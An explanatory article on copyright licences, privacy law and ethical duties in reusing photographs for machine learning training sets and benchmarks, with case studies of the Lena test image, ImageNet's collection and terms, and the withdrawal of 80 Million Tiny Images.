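# Copyright licences and ethical duties in reusing photographs for machine learning and benchmarks

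## Who has rights in a photograph, and what machine learning does with it

Machine learning systems that recognise, describe or generate images learn from a collection of photographs, often millions of them, called a training set. Researchers test how well the systems work on a benchmark, a fixed set of data that everyone shares so that results are comparable. Most laboratories copy the photographs from magazines, stock agencies, photo-sharing sites and the open web rather than taking their own.

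Copyright law determines whether such copying needs permission, and from whom, but not whether it is ethical. A researcher can hold a valid licence (permission from the copyright owner to use a work on stated terms) for a picture of a woman who would be appalled to find her face in a surveillance test. Copying can also infringe copyright even when everyone involved would gladly have shared the picture. The parties involved are usually the photographer; a publisher, meaning a firm such as a magazine or stock agency that owns photographs or licenses them out; and the subject, meaning anyone visible in the picture.

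### Who owns the copyright

Copyright in a photograph begins when the photographer takes it, with no need for registration or a © symbol. It covers the photographer's choices, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Photographs* lists as the selection and positioning of the subject, the lens, camera placement, angle, lighting and timing. If members of a camera club each photograph the Washington Monument, each owns the copyright in their own picture but not in the view. Similarly, people do not own the copyright in a photograph just because they appear in it. The U.S. Copyright Office's public leaflet *Photography & Copyright* (2019) warns people who own a print that they do not own the copyright "even if it is a photo of you".

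Only the copyright owner may copy the picture, sell copies, adapt it and display it publicly. The owner is usually the photographer, but employers own the copyright in what their staff photographers shoot. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What Photographers Should Know about Copyright* explains that, under the American rule on "works made for hire", a magazine that commissions a picture counts as its author if there is an express agreement to that effect and the purpose is one that the statute names. In Britain, a freelancer keeps the copyright unless the contract transfers it, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright notice*. If the contract doesn't address copyright, the client may get only an implied licence for the purpose of the commission and need a further licence for any other use. A magazine that commissioned a portrait for one issue may well have no right to license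 it for a training set.

Stock agencies and picture libraries either own copyrights or have the owners' permission to license them. Their contracts can also restrict how customers use a picture, even one whose copyright has expired. A contract binds only the parties to it, so someone who finds the same file elsewhere is not bound by those terms.

Britain and most of Europe also grant moral rights, which protect the author's connection with the work and which the author keeps after selling the copyright. A British photographer can claim credit if he or she has "asserted" the right to it, and can object to "derogatory treatment", an alteration that damages the photographer's reputation. Dataset builders routinely crop and shrink pictures, but a photographer would struggle to show that a thumbnail had damaged his or her reputation. Missing credit is a more realistic complaint, but the assertion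 is often in the file's metadata, which uploading can accidentally erase. Deliberately erasing metadata that identifies the copyright owner is unlawful.

### What the subject has instead

Appearing in a photograph does not give a person copyright in it. Subjects have to rely on other areas of law, which vary by country and mostly deal with how someone later uses the picture.

Privacy law is the oldest of these. In England a person can sue for misuse of private information. The claim protects "the right to control the dissemination of information about one's private life", a phrase that 5RB's *Privacy law* (2021) quotes from the leading case. Most claims concern publication in the media, but narrower disclosure can also qualify, so a dataset shared only among laboratories is not automatically exempt. Swan Turton's *Hello decision recognises legal right of privacy* describes a ruling on a magazine's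 unauthorised wedding pictures, in which the court accepted that photographs showing what an event and its guests looked like can merit protection in themselves. Many American states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. This right suits advertising but is hard to apply to a free research dataset.

Data protection law covers far more pictures. In the European Union and Britain, a photograph of an identifiable person is that person's personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and GDPR for photographers* (2019). Taking a snapshot in the street normally falls under an exemption for household activity. According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, selling the picture or posting it publicly can take the photographer outside that exemption,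 and the photographer must then show a lawful basis for using the data. Consent is only one of several lawful bases, so the subject can object and demand reasons but often cannot block the use.

Stricter rules apply to biometric data, which means measurements of the body that can identify someone. *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, treats a photograph as biometric data only when somebody processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification. The *Biometric data guidance* from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, places biometric data used to identify individuals in a "special category" with stricter conditions. The same portrait can therefore be ordinary personal data in a dataset for recognising furniture and special category data in a face recognition system. An Illinois statute requires private companies to get a written release before they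 collect scans of face geometry.

Copyright lets a photographer object to the copying itself, but the person photographed generally has to show something more, such as a private scene, a commercial use or an attempt at identification, and has to live in a place where the law recognises that objection.

### Licence, exception, toleration, infringement

A photograph can get into a dataset in four ways, and the file looks the same in each.

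The dataset builder may have a licence, such as a paid contract with an agency or a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that lets anyone reuse a work, often on conditions. A licence can grant only the rights that the person giving it holds.

A copyright exception makes a use lawful without the owner's permission, and sometimes against the owner's express wishes. The main American exception is fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing four factors. The European Union has two data-mining exceptions that allow copying for automated analysis. One covers research organisations, and the other covers everyone, unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right.

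The owner may also tolerate the use. *Tolerated Use* (Wu, 2008) described a mass of copying that is "technically infringing, but nonetheless tolerated", and argued that a new arrangement was emerging in which a use continues until the owner gives notice. Some owners tolerate a use out of goodwill, but others don't know about it or can't afford to challenge it. A photographer must register a United States work before suing in federal court, and few people register their holiday pictures. A cheaper tribunal hears disputes under $30,000, but it also requires an application to register, and participation is voluntary. An owner's silence is therefore poor evidence of consent, and an owner who has tolerated a photograph's use in a dataset can withdraw that toleration by letter.

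Using a photograph without a licence is infringement if no exception applies. Owners who object often ask for a retrospective licence fee first. If that fails, a court can award compensation and costs, and the infringer may have to remove every copy.

### From photograph to dataset, step by step

Copyright covers particular acts, so it matters exactly what a laboratory does with a picture. The fullest official account of these acts is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, which the Office issued in a pre-publication version in May 2025. It concerns generative systems, but the early steps it describes are much the same for any system that learns from images.

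Downloading a photograph makes a copy, as does moving the file to another disk, converting its format, or saving a modified version in a filtered subset. Most of those who commented to the U.S. Copyright Office accepted this or did not dispute it. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. Stripping out the author's name or the title during the process may also breach a separate U.S. ban on removing such information.

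Next, someone labels each picture with a category, a caption or a name. Writing "chair" beside a photograph copies nothing from it, but sending the photograph to the labeller makes a copy. Labelling may affect the person in a photograph more than any other step, because a name identifies them and a category can insult them, and copyright law has no rule about either.

The builder may then publish the dataset as files or as links. Publishing files gives every user a copy and makes the pictures available to the public, both of which need the owner's permission or an exception. A link dataset gives out only web addresses and descriptions. British guidance treats ordinary linking as needing no permission if the owner agreed to the picture going online and the link does not get round a paywall. Building and using a link dataset still involves copying, however. The builders of LAION-5B, a very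 large link dataset from a German non-profit organisation, said that they had downloaded the images and then discarded them, and that every researcher who wants to use the dataset must download them again. The U.S. Copyright Office cited these statements against a professor who had told it that the builders never downloaded any images. The copying is therefore repeated by many users, who may never have looked at the terms.

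Training starts by copying the pictures again, onto fast storage. The software then loads them in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Whether a batch in working memory is a copy under American law depends on how long it stays there. One appeal court held that software loaded into memory for long enough to let a technician diagnose a fault was a copy. Another held that fragments of a television programme, buffered for no more than 1.2 seconds, were not copies. The distinction matters little in practice, because the downloaded files are copies anyway.

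It is harder to say whether the finished model contains copies. The U.S. Copyright Office sees a strong argument that it does if it can reproduce a training picture that was not included in the prompt. Its example is an image generator that, when given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a near-duplicate of a portrait from its training set. If the weights of such a model are a copy, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy.

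European law treats the earlier stages in much the same way. In Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker reasons that training normally involves reproduction because European law counts even partial and temporary copies. Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, agreed in November 2026 in a case that a Hungarian news publisher had brought against Google. He wrote in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training a language model involves acts of reproduction, and he thought that the data-mining exception generally permits them. His opinion carries limited weight on this point because he considered the questions about training hypothetical and called some of his answers to such questions provisional, and because the case is about text. The judges have yet to rule and are free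 to disagree, according to the press notice on the opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

To test a system, the tester loads the pictures and records the system's answers without changing its weights. Like training, this requires a stored copy of each picture.

Last, a researcher may print the photograph in a paper to show what the system got right or wrong. An exception for automated analysis fits this use poorly, because the paper's readers look at the picture themselves. The researcher needs a licence or another exception, such as fair use.

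### How a benchmark differs from a training set

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a dataset from a task. A task is a mapping from inputs to outputs, say from a photograph to the name of the object in it, and a dataset is a collection of examples of that mapping. The task becomes a benchmark when researchers use it to compare competing systems. Many datasets have one part for training systems and another for testing them, though training and testing use photographs very differently.

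A benchmark is usually much smaller than a training set, so asking permission is feasible. Writing to the owners of a thousand pictures takes a few weeks' work, but it would be impossible to do the same for a billion.

A benchmark is also fixed. Paullada and colleagues report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the original procedure and images from the same period, the new version had different statistical properties. Pictures in a benchmark are therefore not freely interchangeable, and its maintainer has a scientific motive to refuse removal requests, because old and new scores would no longer be strictly comparable. The builder of a huge training set can drop one picture with no noticeable effect, but the person pictured may gain little, because deleting the file does not change a model that has already learned from it.

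Researchers study benchmark failures one by one, and they show the same examples on slides and reprint them for years. A person whose photograph is in a benchmark may therefore become familiar to a whole profession. The same person would probably go unnoticed among the millions in a very large training set, because nobody can inspect more than a small fraction of it.

### Duties that no court enforces

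An ethical obligation is a duty that holds whether or not a court would enforce it. The usual duties in reusing photographs are to get consent, give credit, pay, avoid harm and honour a refusal. Credit and payment are owed mainly to the photographer, while the duty to avoid harm mostly concerns the subject. Consent and refusal concern both, and a photographer's consent does not replace the subject's. The duties can also conflict, for example when a credit line that links to the photographer's page leads a stranger to the subject's name.

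Consent is the most demanding of them. Informed consent means that a person agrees freely after being told what the use is and what it may lead to. In *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a team at Cornell University adds that agreeing to be in a dataset does not mean agreeing to every use of it. The team reviewed 14 datasets of people and found that 11 were no longer publicly available. It had picked datasets that were either widely used or publicly criticised, so the figure can't be generalised to the whole field.

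In one of those cases, the wrong may have had little to do with copyright. In 2014 researchers at Duke University filmed students on campus, without notice or consent, for a dataset called Duke MTMC. They shot the footage themselves, so they needed no outside photographer's licence. They withdrew the dataset in 2019 after criticism, and acknowledged that they had departed from the protocol their ethics board had approved by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. Researchers who built another campus dataset had advertised the students' ignorance of the camera as a merit, because people who do not know they are being filmed do not pose.

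### A wedding photograph

Suppose a couple in Leeds hire a freelance photographer for their wedding. One picture shows them dancing, with a cousin and a waiter behind them. It appears on a photo-sharing site, and a research group collects it for a dataset of faces.

The photographer owns the copyright, so the couple need the photographer's permission to post the picture, even though they paid for it, as the Intellectual Property Office explains. But anyone who commissions a photograph for private and domestic purposes can stop others from issuing it to the public, exhibiting it or putting it online, so the photographer also needs the couple's permission to post it. Chambers' *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists this right as current British law under section 85 of the copyright statute, and the Irish Statute Book's *Copyright and Related Rights Act, 2000*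 (2000) contains a very similar one. The right belongs to whoever commissioned the photograph, so if the bride's mother hired the photographer, she holds it. Appearing in the picture does not confer the right, so the cousin and the waiter do not have it.

If the photographer posts the picture under a Creative Commons licence without asking the couple, a research group that keeps to the licence's conditions does not infringe copyright. The couple can still forbid the group from publishing the file in its dataset. If the group only downloads the file and trains a model in private, their right under section 85 does not apply, because it covers only acts that put the picture before the public.

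If the couple post the wedding photograph under a Creative Commons licence, they are licensing something they do not own. A group that relies on that licence infringes the photographer's copyright, even in good faith, unless an exception applies, such as the British one for non-commercial research. Even linking to the photograph is less safe than usual, because the copyright owner never agreed to the posting. The photographer may well have seen the couple's page and tolerated it as free advertising, but it would be a stretch to infer that they would also tolerate the photograph's use in a face dataset.

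In either version, all four people in the picture can object under data protection law, and their objection is stronger if the group uses their faces to identify them. But they can object only if they know about the use, and the waiter almost certainly does not. A group that took its duties seriously would blur the waiter's face or pick another picture, even though no copyright owner had asked it to.

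The table assumes British law and a user who has neither a licence nor an exception.

| Step | Photographer who owns the copyright | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and storage (copy) | Can forbid | Can forbid if it owns the copyright; can hold its customers to their contract | Can object under data protection law |
| Labelling (copy only if files go to labellers) | Can forbid the copies, not the labels | As for download | Can object, with more force if the label names them |
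| Publication as files (copy) | Can forbid | As for download | Can object; can sue if the scene is private; can forbid if they commissioned the picture for private purposes |
| Publication as links (usually no copy) | Usually cannot forbid if the picture is online with permission | Usually cannot forbid, except by contract | Can object if the link and description identify them |
| Training and testing (copy) | Can forbid | As for download | Can object; stricter rules apply if the system identifies faces |
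| Printing in a paper (copy) | Can forbid; can claim credit if asserted | As for download | As for publication as files |

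## The Lena test image

For about fifty years, image-processing engineers tested their methods on part of a photograph from Playboy. The people who first scanned it did not ask permission from the magazine or from the woman pictured, Lena Forsén. Forsén, a Swede, was 21 when she appeared in the centrefold of the November 1972 issue, photographed by Dwight Hooker. Engineers call the picture "Lena" or "Lenna". Playboy added the extra n at her suggestion, so that readers would pronounce her name properly.

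### How a centrefold became a standard

Jamie Hutchinson told the story of the scan in the IEEE Professional Communication Society Newsletter (2001). (The IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional body that publishes many of the field's journals.) In June or July 1973, Alexander Sawchuk, then an assistant professor at the University of Southern California (USC), and two colleagues were searching the laboratory for something to scan for a conference paper. They were tired of their usual test pictures and wanted a glossy print with a human face. Somebody happened to walk in with a recent Playboy.

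The team tore off the top third of the centrefold and wrapped it round the drum of a scanner that read 100 lines to the inch. They wanted 512 lines, so they scanned the top 5.12 inches, which cropped the picture at Forsén's shoulders. A software error lost one line, and a timing fault stretched the image slightly. They were in a hurry, so they duplicated the top line to reach 512 and kept the result.

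Visitors to the laboratory asked for copies to compare their own compression methods with USC's. Compression makes an image file smaller, often by discarding detail, and the simplest way to compare two methods is to try both on the same picture. David Munson, who edited the journal IEEE Transactions on Image Processing, explained in *A Note on Lena* (1996) that the scan had a "nice mixture of detail, flat regions, shading, and texture". Flat regions reveal any blotches a method adds, and texture reveals any smearing. People are also good at spotting errors in a face, as Chicago magazine pointed out. Munson also attributed the picture's success to the fact that the researchers were mostly men who liked looking at an attractive woman.

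USC first distributed its collection of test images in 1977, according to the USC Signal and Image Processing Institute's *The USC-SIPI Image Database*. By 1991 USC had supplied the Lena scan, for a fee, to researchers worldwide. Later the picture also came bundled with software. Dee (2014), in *How a photo from Playboy became part of scientific culture*, reported finding 18 copies on her computer, although she had never used the picture in her computer vision research or deliberately downloaded it. The standard download of OpenCV, a free computer vision library, contained it at least twice.

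### Playboy finds out

Playboy did not know that researchers were using the picture until July 1991, when the journal Optical Engineering printed it on its cover. The magazine wrote to the journal's publisher, the learned society SPIE, and told it to request authorisation for all further use of Playboy's images. SPIE's publications director, Eric Pepper, telephoned Playboy to explain what researchers did with the picture. Pepper told Hutchinson that Playboy then agreed not to interfere "as long as the use was for research and education". The journal's editor reported the understanding in January 1992 and reminded authors, in bold type, to get permission before using other people's property.

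The Pudding's *Can Data Die?* (2021) instead describes Playboy threatening to sue and the engineers fighting back and winning. Hutchinson's version seems better supported, because it comes from the man who made the call. Playboy also came to see some value in the publicity. The Pudding quotes a Playboy vice-president: "We decided we should exploit this because it is a phenomenon."

Playboy did not give up its claim, however. A footnote in the mathematics text *Elliptic partial differential equations from an elementary viewpoint* (2021) quotes a notice that Playboy "owns the copyright in and to this photograph". The book uses a portrait of the mathematician Gauss to demonstrate image processing.

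Because Playboy never sued, no court decided whether it was fair use to scan the page, charge for copies or print the picture in journals. Researchers relied on the magazine's tolerance. That was not enough for the volunteers behind Debian, a free operating system, who accept only material that anyone may reuse and modify. Debian's automatic checker reports an error if a software package contains the picture, which Debian's *license-problem-non-free-img-lenna* describes as "distributable but not free". Debian cites Hutchinson for this, so the claim that the picture is distributable rests on Pepper's recollection of a phone call.

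Researchers on copyright protection were developing watermarks, hidden marks that identify a picture's owner, and testing them on pictures they had no licence to use. *The information hiding homepage*, a website about this kind of research, called the practice "somewhat hypocritical".

### Munson declines to ban it

While Munson was editor, a number of people, most of them men, suggested that his journal consider banning the picture because it came from a magazine that some saw as degrading to women. Munson replied in a January 1996 editorial, at the end of his term. He sympathised, but he thought censorship was for extreme cases only. He was also unsure whether the precedent would require the journal to ban a test video of cheerleaders or appoint a panel to rule on acceptable imagery.

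He had expected the picture to fall out of use as others became available. Its use had declined, but it still appeared so often that he imagined it must irritate its opponents. He therefore asked authors to choose another picture whenever it would serve equally well. "After all, why needlessly upset colleagues?" he wrote. He also hoped that researchers might devise compression methods that worked on a broader class of images "instead of being tuned to Lena".

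Munson's only mention of Forsén's reaction was a second-hand report that she was amazed by her fame. He did not discuss whether she had agreed to the use of her photograph or say that anyone had raised the question with him.

Some editors did ban the picture in the 1990s. Hutchinson reports that Sunny Bains excluded it from the photonics publications she edited, that women wrote to thank her, and that nobody complained that the policy had compromised their work. PWS Publishing would not let Theo Pavlidis use it in a computer graphics textbook in 1996, so he used pictures of vases and flowers. These bans were small, but they suggest that a ban would have caused Munson's authors little practical difficulty.

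### What Forsén was told and what she came to want

The fullest account of Forsén's side is Linda Kinstler's profile for Wired, which Brandknew reprinted as *Finding Lena, the Patron Saint of JPEGs*. In 1971 Forsén was newly married and living in Chicago, and her husband encouraged her to sign up with a modelling agency. Hooker asked whether she might be interested in some "Playboy pictures". "I didn't really know what that was," she told Kinstler, but her husband thought it was cool and they needed the money. Kinstler does not say how much Forsén earned, but reports that her one regret was not being paid more. Neither Kinstler nor Hutchinson mentions her being paid for the picture's use in research, even though USC had charged for copies.

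She learned of that use only in 1988, fifteen years after the scan, when a Swedish computer publication interviewed her. She was "pleasantly amused", according to City University of Hong Kong's *Lenna 97*. In 1997 she attended an imaging conference in Boston, where she signed autographs and posed for pictures, and the organisers gave her a clock inscribed to "The First Lady of the Internet". She was a special guest at a conference in Quebec City in 2015. In Kinstler's January 2019 profile, she was still "really proud of that picture". She found it hard to see why a crop that stopped at her shoulders was a big deal, but the idea that it might hurt or discourage young women alarmed her. Kinstler sent her some articles about the dispute, and concluded that nobody had thought to tell her much about what had become of the picture.

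Later that year Forsén appeared in *Losing Lena*, a documentary made for a campaign against the picture. InsideHook's *How a Nude "Playboy" Photo Became a Fixture in the Tech World* quotes her as saying in the film, "It's time I retired from tech, too." TechTheLead's *More Science Publications Ban the Use of A Famous Playboy Photo* found no further public statement from her up to the IEEE's ban in 2024.

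Although the words come from a campaign film and may not have been entirely her own, she had more than four years to disown them before the IEEE acted on them. She could also be proud of the picture and still want people to stop using it. The film does not make clear whether she was mainly tired of the attention or had come to agree with the young women who objected.

### The bans, and whose wishes counted

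Several publishers restricted use of the picture before Forsén asked them to. Nature Nanotechnology announced in 2018 that it would no longer consider papers containing it. SPIE, whose cover had alerted Playboy, decided the same year to refuse the picture from July 2019 unless authors had a convincing scientific justification. It noted that many people found the picture's use degrading to women because of its source, and argued that a 1970s scan was no longer a good standard. IOP Publishing's *Inappropriate images* sets out a similar ban, on the ground that the picture and its history conflict with the publisher's commitment to inclusivity in science.

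The IEEE posted *New Guidelines for Using the "Lena Image"* (2024) for its editors on 1 February. In late March its Computer Society told members that it would not accept papers with the picture after 1 April, as Benj Edwards (2024) reported in *Playboy image from 1972 gets ban from IEEE computer journals*. IEEE's *Improve Your Graphics* gives authors two reasons: the organisation's commitment to an inclusive culture, and "respect to the wishes of the subject of the image, Lena Forsén".

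It is hard to tell how much difference her wishes made. The IEEE took more than four years to act on them, and other publishers had reached the same decision without them. In a draft summary of its policies, the IEEE (2024) cites her wishes again but describes the ban as "dedicated to supporting inclusiveness". Her request probably strengthened an argument that publishers were already accepting. Still, a large publisher wrote her wishes into its rules even though she had no copyright claim.

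Unlike Forsén, Playboy had legal power over the image. It could have tried to stop the use at any time after 1991, but it chose to benefit from the attention. Hooker hardly appears in the record, and neither Munson's editorial nor Hutchinson's history names him. If Playboy's copyright notice is right, Hooker could neither license the scan nor forbid it, and it is not known whether he minded its use.

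### Where the picture went, and who still uses it

The Pudding tried to measure how far the picture had spread by September 2021. It searched for combinations of words such as "lenna", "jpg" and "computer vision" and collected 5,300 results from Google Scholar and 1,100 from ordinary Google search. A reverse image search using four versions of the picture found another 720.

These figures count search results rather than papers that used the picture, and they can include articles that criticise it. The author describes a manual check only for the ordinary Google results. The author also stopped at the first 100 pages of results for each search, which would cut more from busy periods than from quiet ones. The Pudding's finding that hits peaked in 1995 is therefore hard to rely on. Its finding that the picture appeared in more than 30 languages in the last decade is safer, since missing results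 could only make that number too low. The Pudding also reported a slow decline in research use after the documentary.

Researchers still use the Lena image. In image encryption, which scrambles pictures so that they look like random noise, *Robust Image Encryption with 2D Hyperchaotic Map and Dynamic DNA-Zigzag Encoding* reported results on it in 2025. *Advanced Encryption Technique for Multimedia Data Using Sudoku-Based Algorithms for Enhanced Security* and *A Hybrid Quantum-Chaos Theory Approach to Image Encryption Using Reservoir Computing* did the same in 2026.

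Other image encryption papers do not use the Lena image. *Image Encryption Scheme Based on Hyper-Chaotic Map and Self-Adaptive Diffusion* (2025) uses Pepper and Baboon, which it describes as the two most widely used images. *A Color Image Encryption Using a 4D Variable-Order Fractional Hyperchaotic System* (2026) uses House, Peppers and Stockton from the USC database. A handful of papers cannot show whether using Lena or avoiding it is more common. The IEEE's rule applies only to its own publications, and only to papers that "include" the image, so it may not cover a table of scores calculated from it.

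### Consent and welcome are separate complaints

Critics often combine two independent complaints about the picture. One is that Forsén never agreed to this use and now wants it to end. The other is that a Playboy model in lectures and journals makes women feel unwelcome in the field. Even if Forsén had signed a contract in 1973 and still loved the attention, that would not help a girl whose classmates were joking about the centrefold. An engineer photographed in overalls who later asked researchers to stop using the picture would also have a fair complaint, even though it made nobody else feel excluded.

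The evidence that the picture made women unwelcome comes mostly from personal accounts. Maddie Zug, a high school senior in Virginia, wrote in The Washington Post in 2015 that it had drawn sexual comments from the boys in her class. Deanna Needell, a mathematician with similar memories from college, acquired the rights to a head shot of the male model Fabio Lanzoni in protest and used it in her research with a colleague. Dee saw Lena six times in one day at a 2013 conference. She found the picture part of the "drip-drip-drip of strangeness" of working among men, but she had also grown fond of it. One feminist told Munson that the controversy itself infuriated her.

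This evidence supports Munson's request to use a different image where possible, since changing a test picture usually takes an author little effort. It doesn't show how many women the Lena picture put off, or whether any left the field because of it, and it is weaker support for the view that a ban would change the culture. The historian Marie Hicks told Kinstler that without Playboy, the researchers would almost certainly have picked "another picture of a pretty white woman".

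The strength of the complaint about consent depends on Forsén and has changed over time. She had agreed to appear in a magazine, in an issue that sold more than seven million copies, so the picture was never private. But she had not agreed to its use as a laboratory standard for decades, and she could not object until 1988 because she did not know about it. For the next thirty years the complaint was fairly weak because, although nobody had asked her permission, she knew about the use and seemed to enjoy it, but it has been much stronger since 2019.

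### The case for keeping it

Aleksandr Romanov, an engineer in Moscow, defended the picture in *In Memory of Lenna*, on the blog of Communications of the ACM. He regards it as a charming piece of the field's history and the bans as "cancel culture", and finds them hypocritical when popular culture is so much more explicit. His defence responds to the complaint that the picture is unwelcoming, but does not address Forsén's request. One reader agreed with him that nothing was wrong with the picture but still thought people should respect her wish.

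The best argument for keeping the image is continuity with older results. Chuck Rosenberg, who ran a website about Lena, also told Hutchinson that many researchers knew the picture well enough to judge a method easily by eye. By 2001, though, he thought it had outlived its usefulness. The video expert Charles Poynton had complained that nobody knew the film, lighting or printing process behind it, so researchers could not tell which features came from the scene and which from its reproduction. Jeff Seideman, an admirer of the picture, later identified the film and camera and wanted to make a better version from Playboy's archives, which suggests that the old one was poor. Digital Camera World's *The patron saint of JPEG has been cancelled* (2024) adds that modern tests need a much greater range between dark and light than a 1970s scan can offer.

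Relying on any single picture is also risky, because a method can work well on that picture and badly on others. In some fields, testing on Lena as well as other pictures adds almost nothing. Encryption researchers measure the percentage of pixels that change in the encrypted picture after a tiny change to the original. In *A Hybrid Quantum-Chaos Theory Approach to Image Encryption Using Reservoir Computing*, this score is 99.64% for both Lena and Baboon at the standard size, and the two differ by 0.02 percentage points at the smaller sizes. When researchers need to compare their results with older work, they can often run the old method on a new picture.

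Defenders also say that the crop is harmless, and Forsén could not see much wrong with it. But Munson recalled that people had objected to the picture's source rather than to the image. The full centrefold is also easy to find online, and Forsén wondered whether the boys in Zug's class had been looking at that.

Lena Forsén's earlier goodwill is a better reason to forgive past use of the picture than to continue using it. She had enjoyed the attention, but she had not promised anyone permanent use. The researchers who would have to stop using the picture had not paid her for it, and the publishers' bans do not apply to papers they have already published.

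Retiring the picture completely is impossible because nobody can recall the copies on other people's computers. Journals can refuse new papers that use it, software projects can delete the file, and USC has removed it from its database, according to Romanov. USC still offers the peppers and the mandrill, which have no human subject who could object. But it warns that it does not own the copyright in most of its images and that the status of many is unknown, so an author who replaces Lena with Peppers may still be using a picture without a licence. Authors who also want to avoid the licensing problem can use a collection such as the one at imagecompression.info, whose pictures anyone may redistribute and publish free of charge.

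## ImageNet and Tiny Images: research use without permission

ImageNet's builders took about 14 million pictures from the web, and the collection became the best-known training set and benchmark for recognising objects. Playboy could complain about the Lena scan because it recognised its picture on a journal's cover, but few photographers could do the same with ImageNet.

### Gathering pictures by search engine

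The paper that introduced ImageNet, Deng (2009), cited an estimate of more than 3 billion photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr alone. According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the ImageNet team took each noun from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered it into several search engines, adding related words and translations to vary the results. Only about one result in ten was right, so the team hired more than 50,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to sort over 160 million candidate images.

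A worker saw a noun, its definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained what the noun described. If enough workers agreed on a picture, the team added it to the dataset. The full dataset grew to 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. Most research has used a smaller set of 1,000 categories and about 1.4 million pictures, which the team prepared for an annual contest, the ImageNet Challenge.

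The workers decided whether a picture showed a particular thing, such as a Burmese cat. No step in the procedure Yang and colleagues describe dealt with who had taken the picture, on what terms the owner had posted it, or whether a person in the background would mind its being used. Search engines also return unauthorised copies alongside photographers' own pages, so a picture's web address is weak evidence of who owns it.

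### What the terms of access can permit

ImageNet stated on its download page that it "does not own the copyright of the images". It therefore offered the public only thumbnails and web addresses, while researchers and students could get the original files on certain conditions, according to the University of Central Florida's *ImageNet* page.

Under the terms ImageNet applied in August 2026, researchers may use the database only for non-commercial research and education. Princeton and Stanford, which grant access, do not warrant that the pictures are free of infringement. Researchers must indemnify both universities against any claim arising from the researchers' use of the database, including their use of "copies of copyrighted images". If a researcher works for a company, the terms also bind the company.

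A researcher who accepts these terms has the universities' permission to download the files, but the universities cannot give the photographers' permission. If a photographer objects, the researcher still needs an exception such as fair use. The non-commercial condition probably makes an exception easier to argue, which may be its main value to users. But it does not reflect the photographers' wishes, and some would surely prefer paid commercial use to free academic use.

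The indemnity suggests that the universities expected objections and wanted someone else to pay for them. In theory, a doctoral student could have to pay Princeton's legal fees if a photographer sued over the student's copy of a picture the ImageNet team had chosen.

ImageNet's terms restrict use of "the Database" and have no clause on models trained with it. Suppose a university group trains a model on ImageNet and publishes the weights, and a company builds them into a phone app. The company never downloaded the pictures or accepted the terms, and the group can argue that its work was research. Even if the universities that run ImageNet could show a breach, the contract claim would belong to them, not to the photographers. A photographer would have to show that the group's copying was unlawful or that the weights contain a copy of the picture. The second is hard to show for a model that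 only outputs labels.

Nobody knows how often this happens. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) examined 65 models in a large public library of image models, all trained on some version of the full dataset. Of these, 38 were trained on Google's or Microsoft's own version of ImageNet. So companies clearly trained models on these pictures, but Luccioni and Crawford could not tell how many commercial products rely on such models.

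### Prabhu and Birhane's audit

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, ran existing software over the Challenge set to detect faces, estimate age and gender, and score nudity. They then used the scores to choose categories to inspect by hand.

One program detected 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures, and another detected 132,201 people. Prabhu and Birhane confirmed that 62 pictures in five categories of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or had been taken up a woman's skirt or covertly on a beach. They also listed 30 categories in which children appeared.

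Sixty-two is a tiny share of more than a million pictures, but the search covered only a few suspicious categories, so the figure is best read as a minimum. The count of people was also too low, since a later count with human checks found faces in nearly three times as many pictures.

The women in these pictures were at risk regardless of the total number of pictures. Prabhu and Birhane report that they could easily match women in them to their real identities using commercial face search engines, and that these women included teachers, medical professionals and professors. They withheld the number of matches and the location of the pictures to avoid drawing attention to them. Outsiders therefore cannot check this claim, but publishing the evidence would have repeated the harm. The audit also raised an ethical problem of its own, because Prabhu and Birhane ran gender classifiers on people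 who had not agreed to it, while calling that technology scientifically flawed and open to abuse.

They asked dataset builders to remove the offending pictures and suggested replacing them with pictures of people who had agreed and been paid. They warned that, with payment, only rich institutions might be able to afford such datasets and most participants might be poor. They also proposed blurring faces, telling workers to filter out unethical pictures during collection, and publishing an "audit card" of known faults with each dataset. Above all, they wanted ethics boards to review large image collections routinely.

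They also argued that a model trained on such pictures is tainted, like a blood diamond. The comparison is imperfect, because buying a diamond funds more mining, whereas downloading old weights pays nobody. Reusing the weights may still do harm by making the method look acceptable to the next team.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The audit had its greatest effect on a different dataset. *Tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2007) described a collection of pictures from image search engines, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The published version, 80 Million Tiny Images, covered more than 53,000 WordNet nouns, and software downloaded the pictures automatically, as Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* explains. Its makers had reported that 23% of the pictures, or about 18 million, contained people.

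Prabhu and Birhane found slurs among the category names in Tiny Images. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with one racist slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Prabhu and Birhane recommended removing the offensive categories. The makers instead withdrew the whole dataset, in the same week that the news site The Register alerted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to The Next Web (2020). In their apology, the makers blamed the automated collection and explained that the pictures were too numerous and too small for people to check reliably. They promised never to put the dataset back online and asked everyone to delete existing copies.

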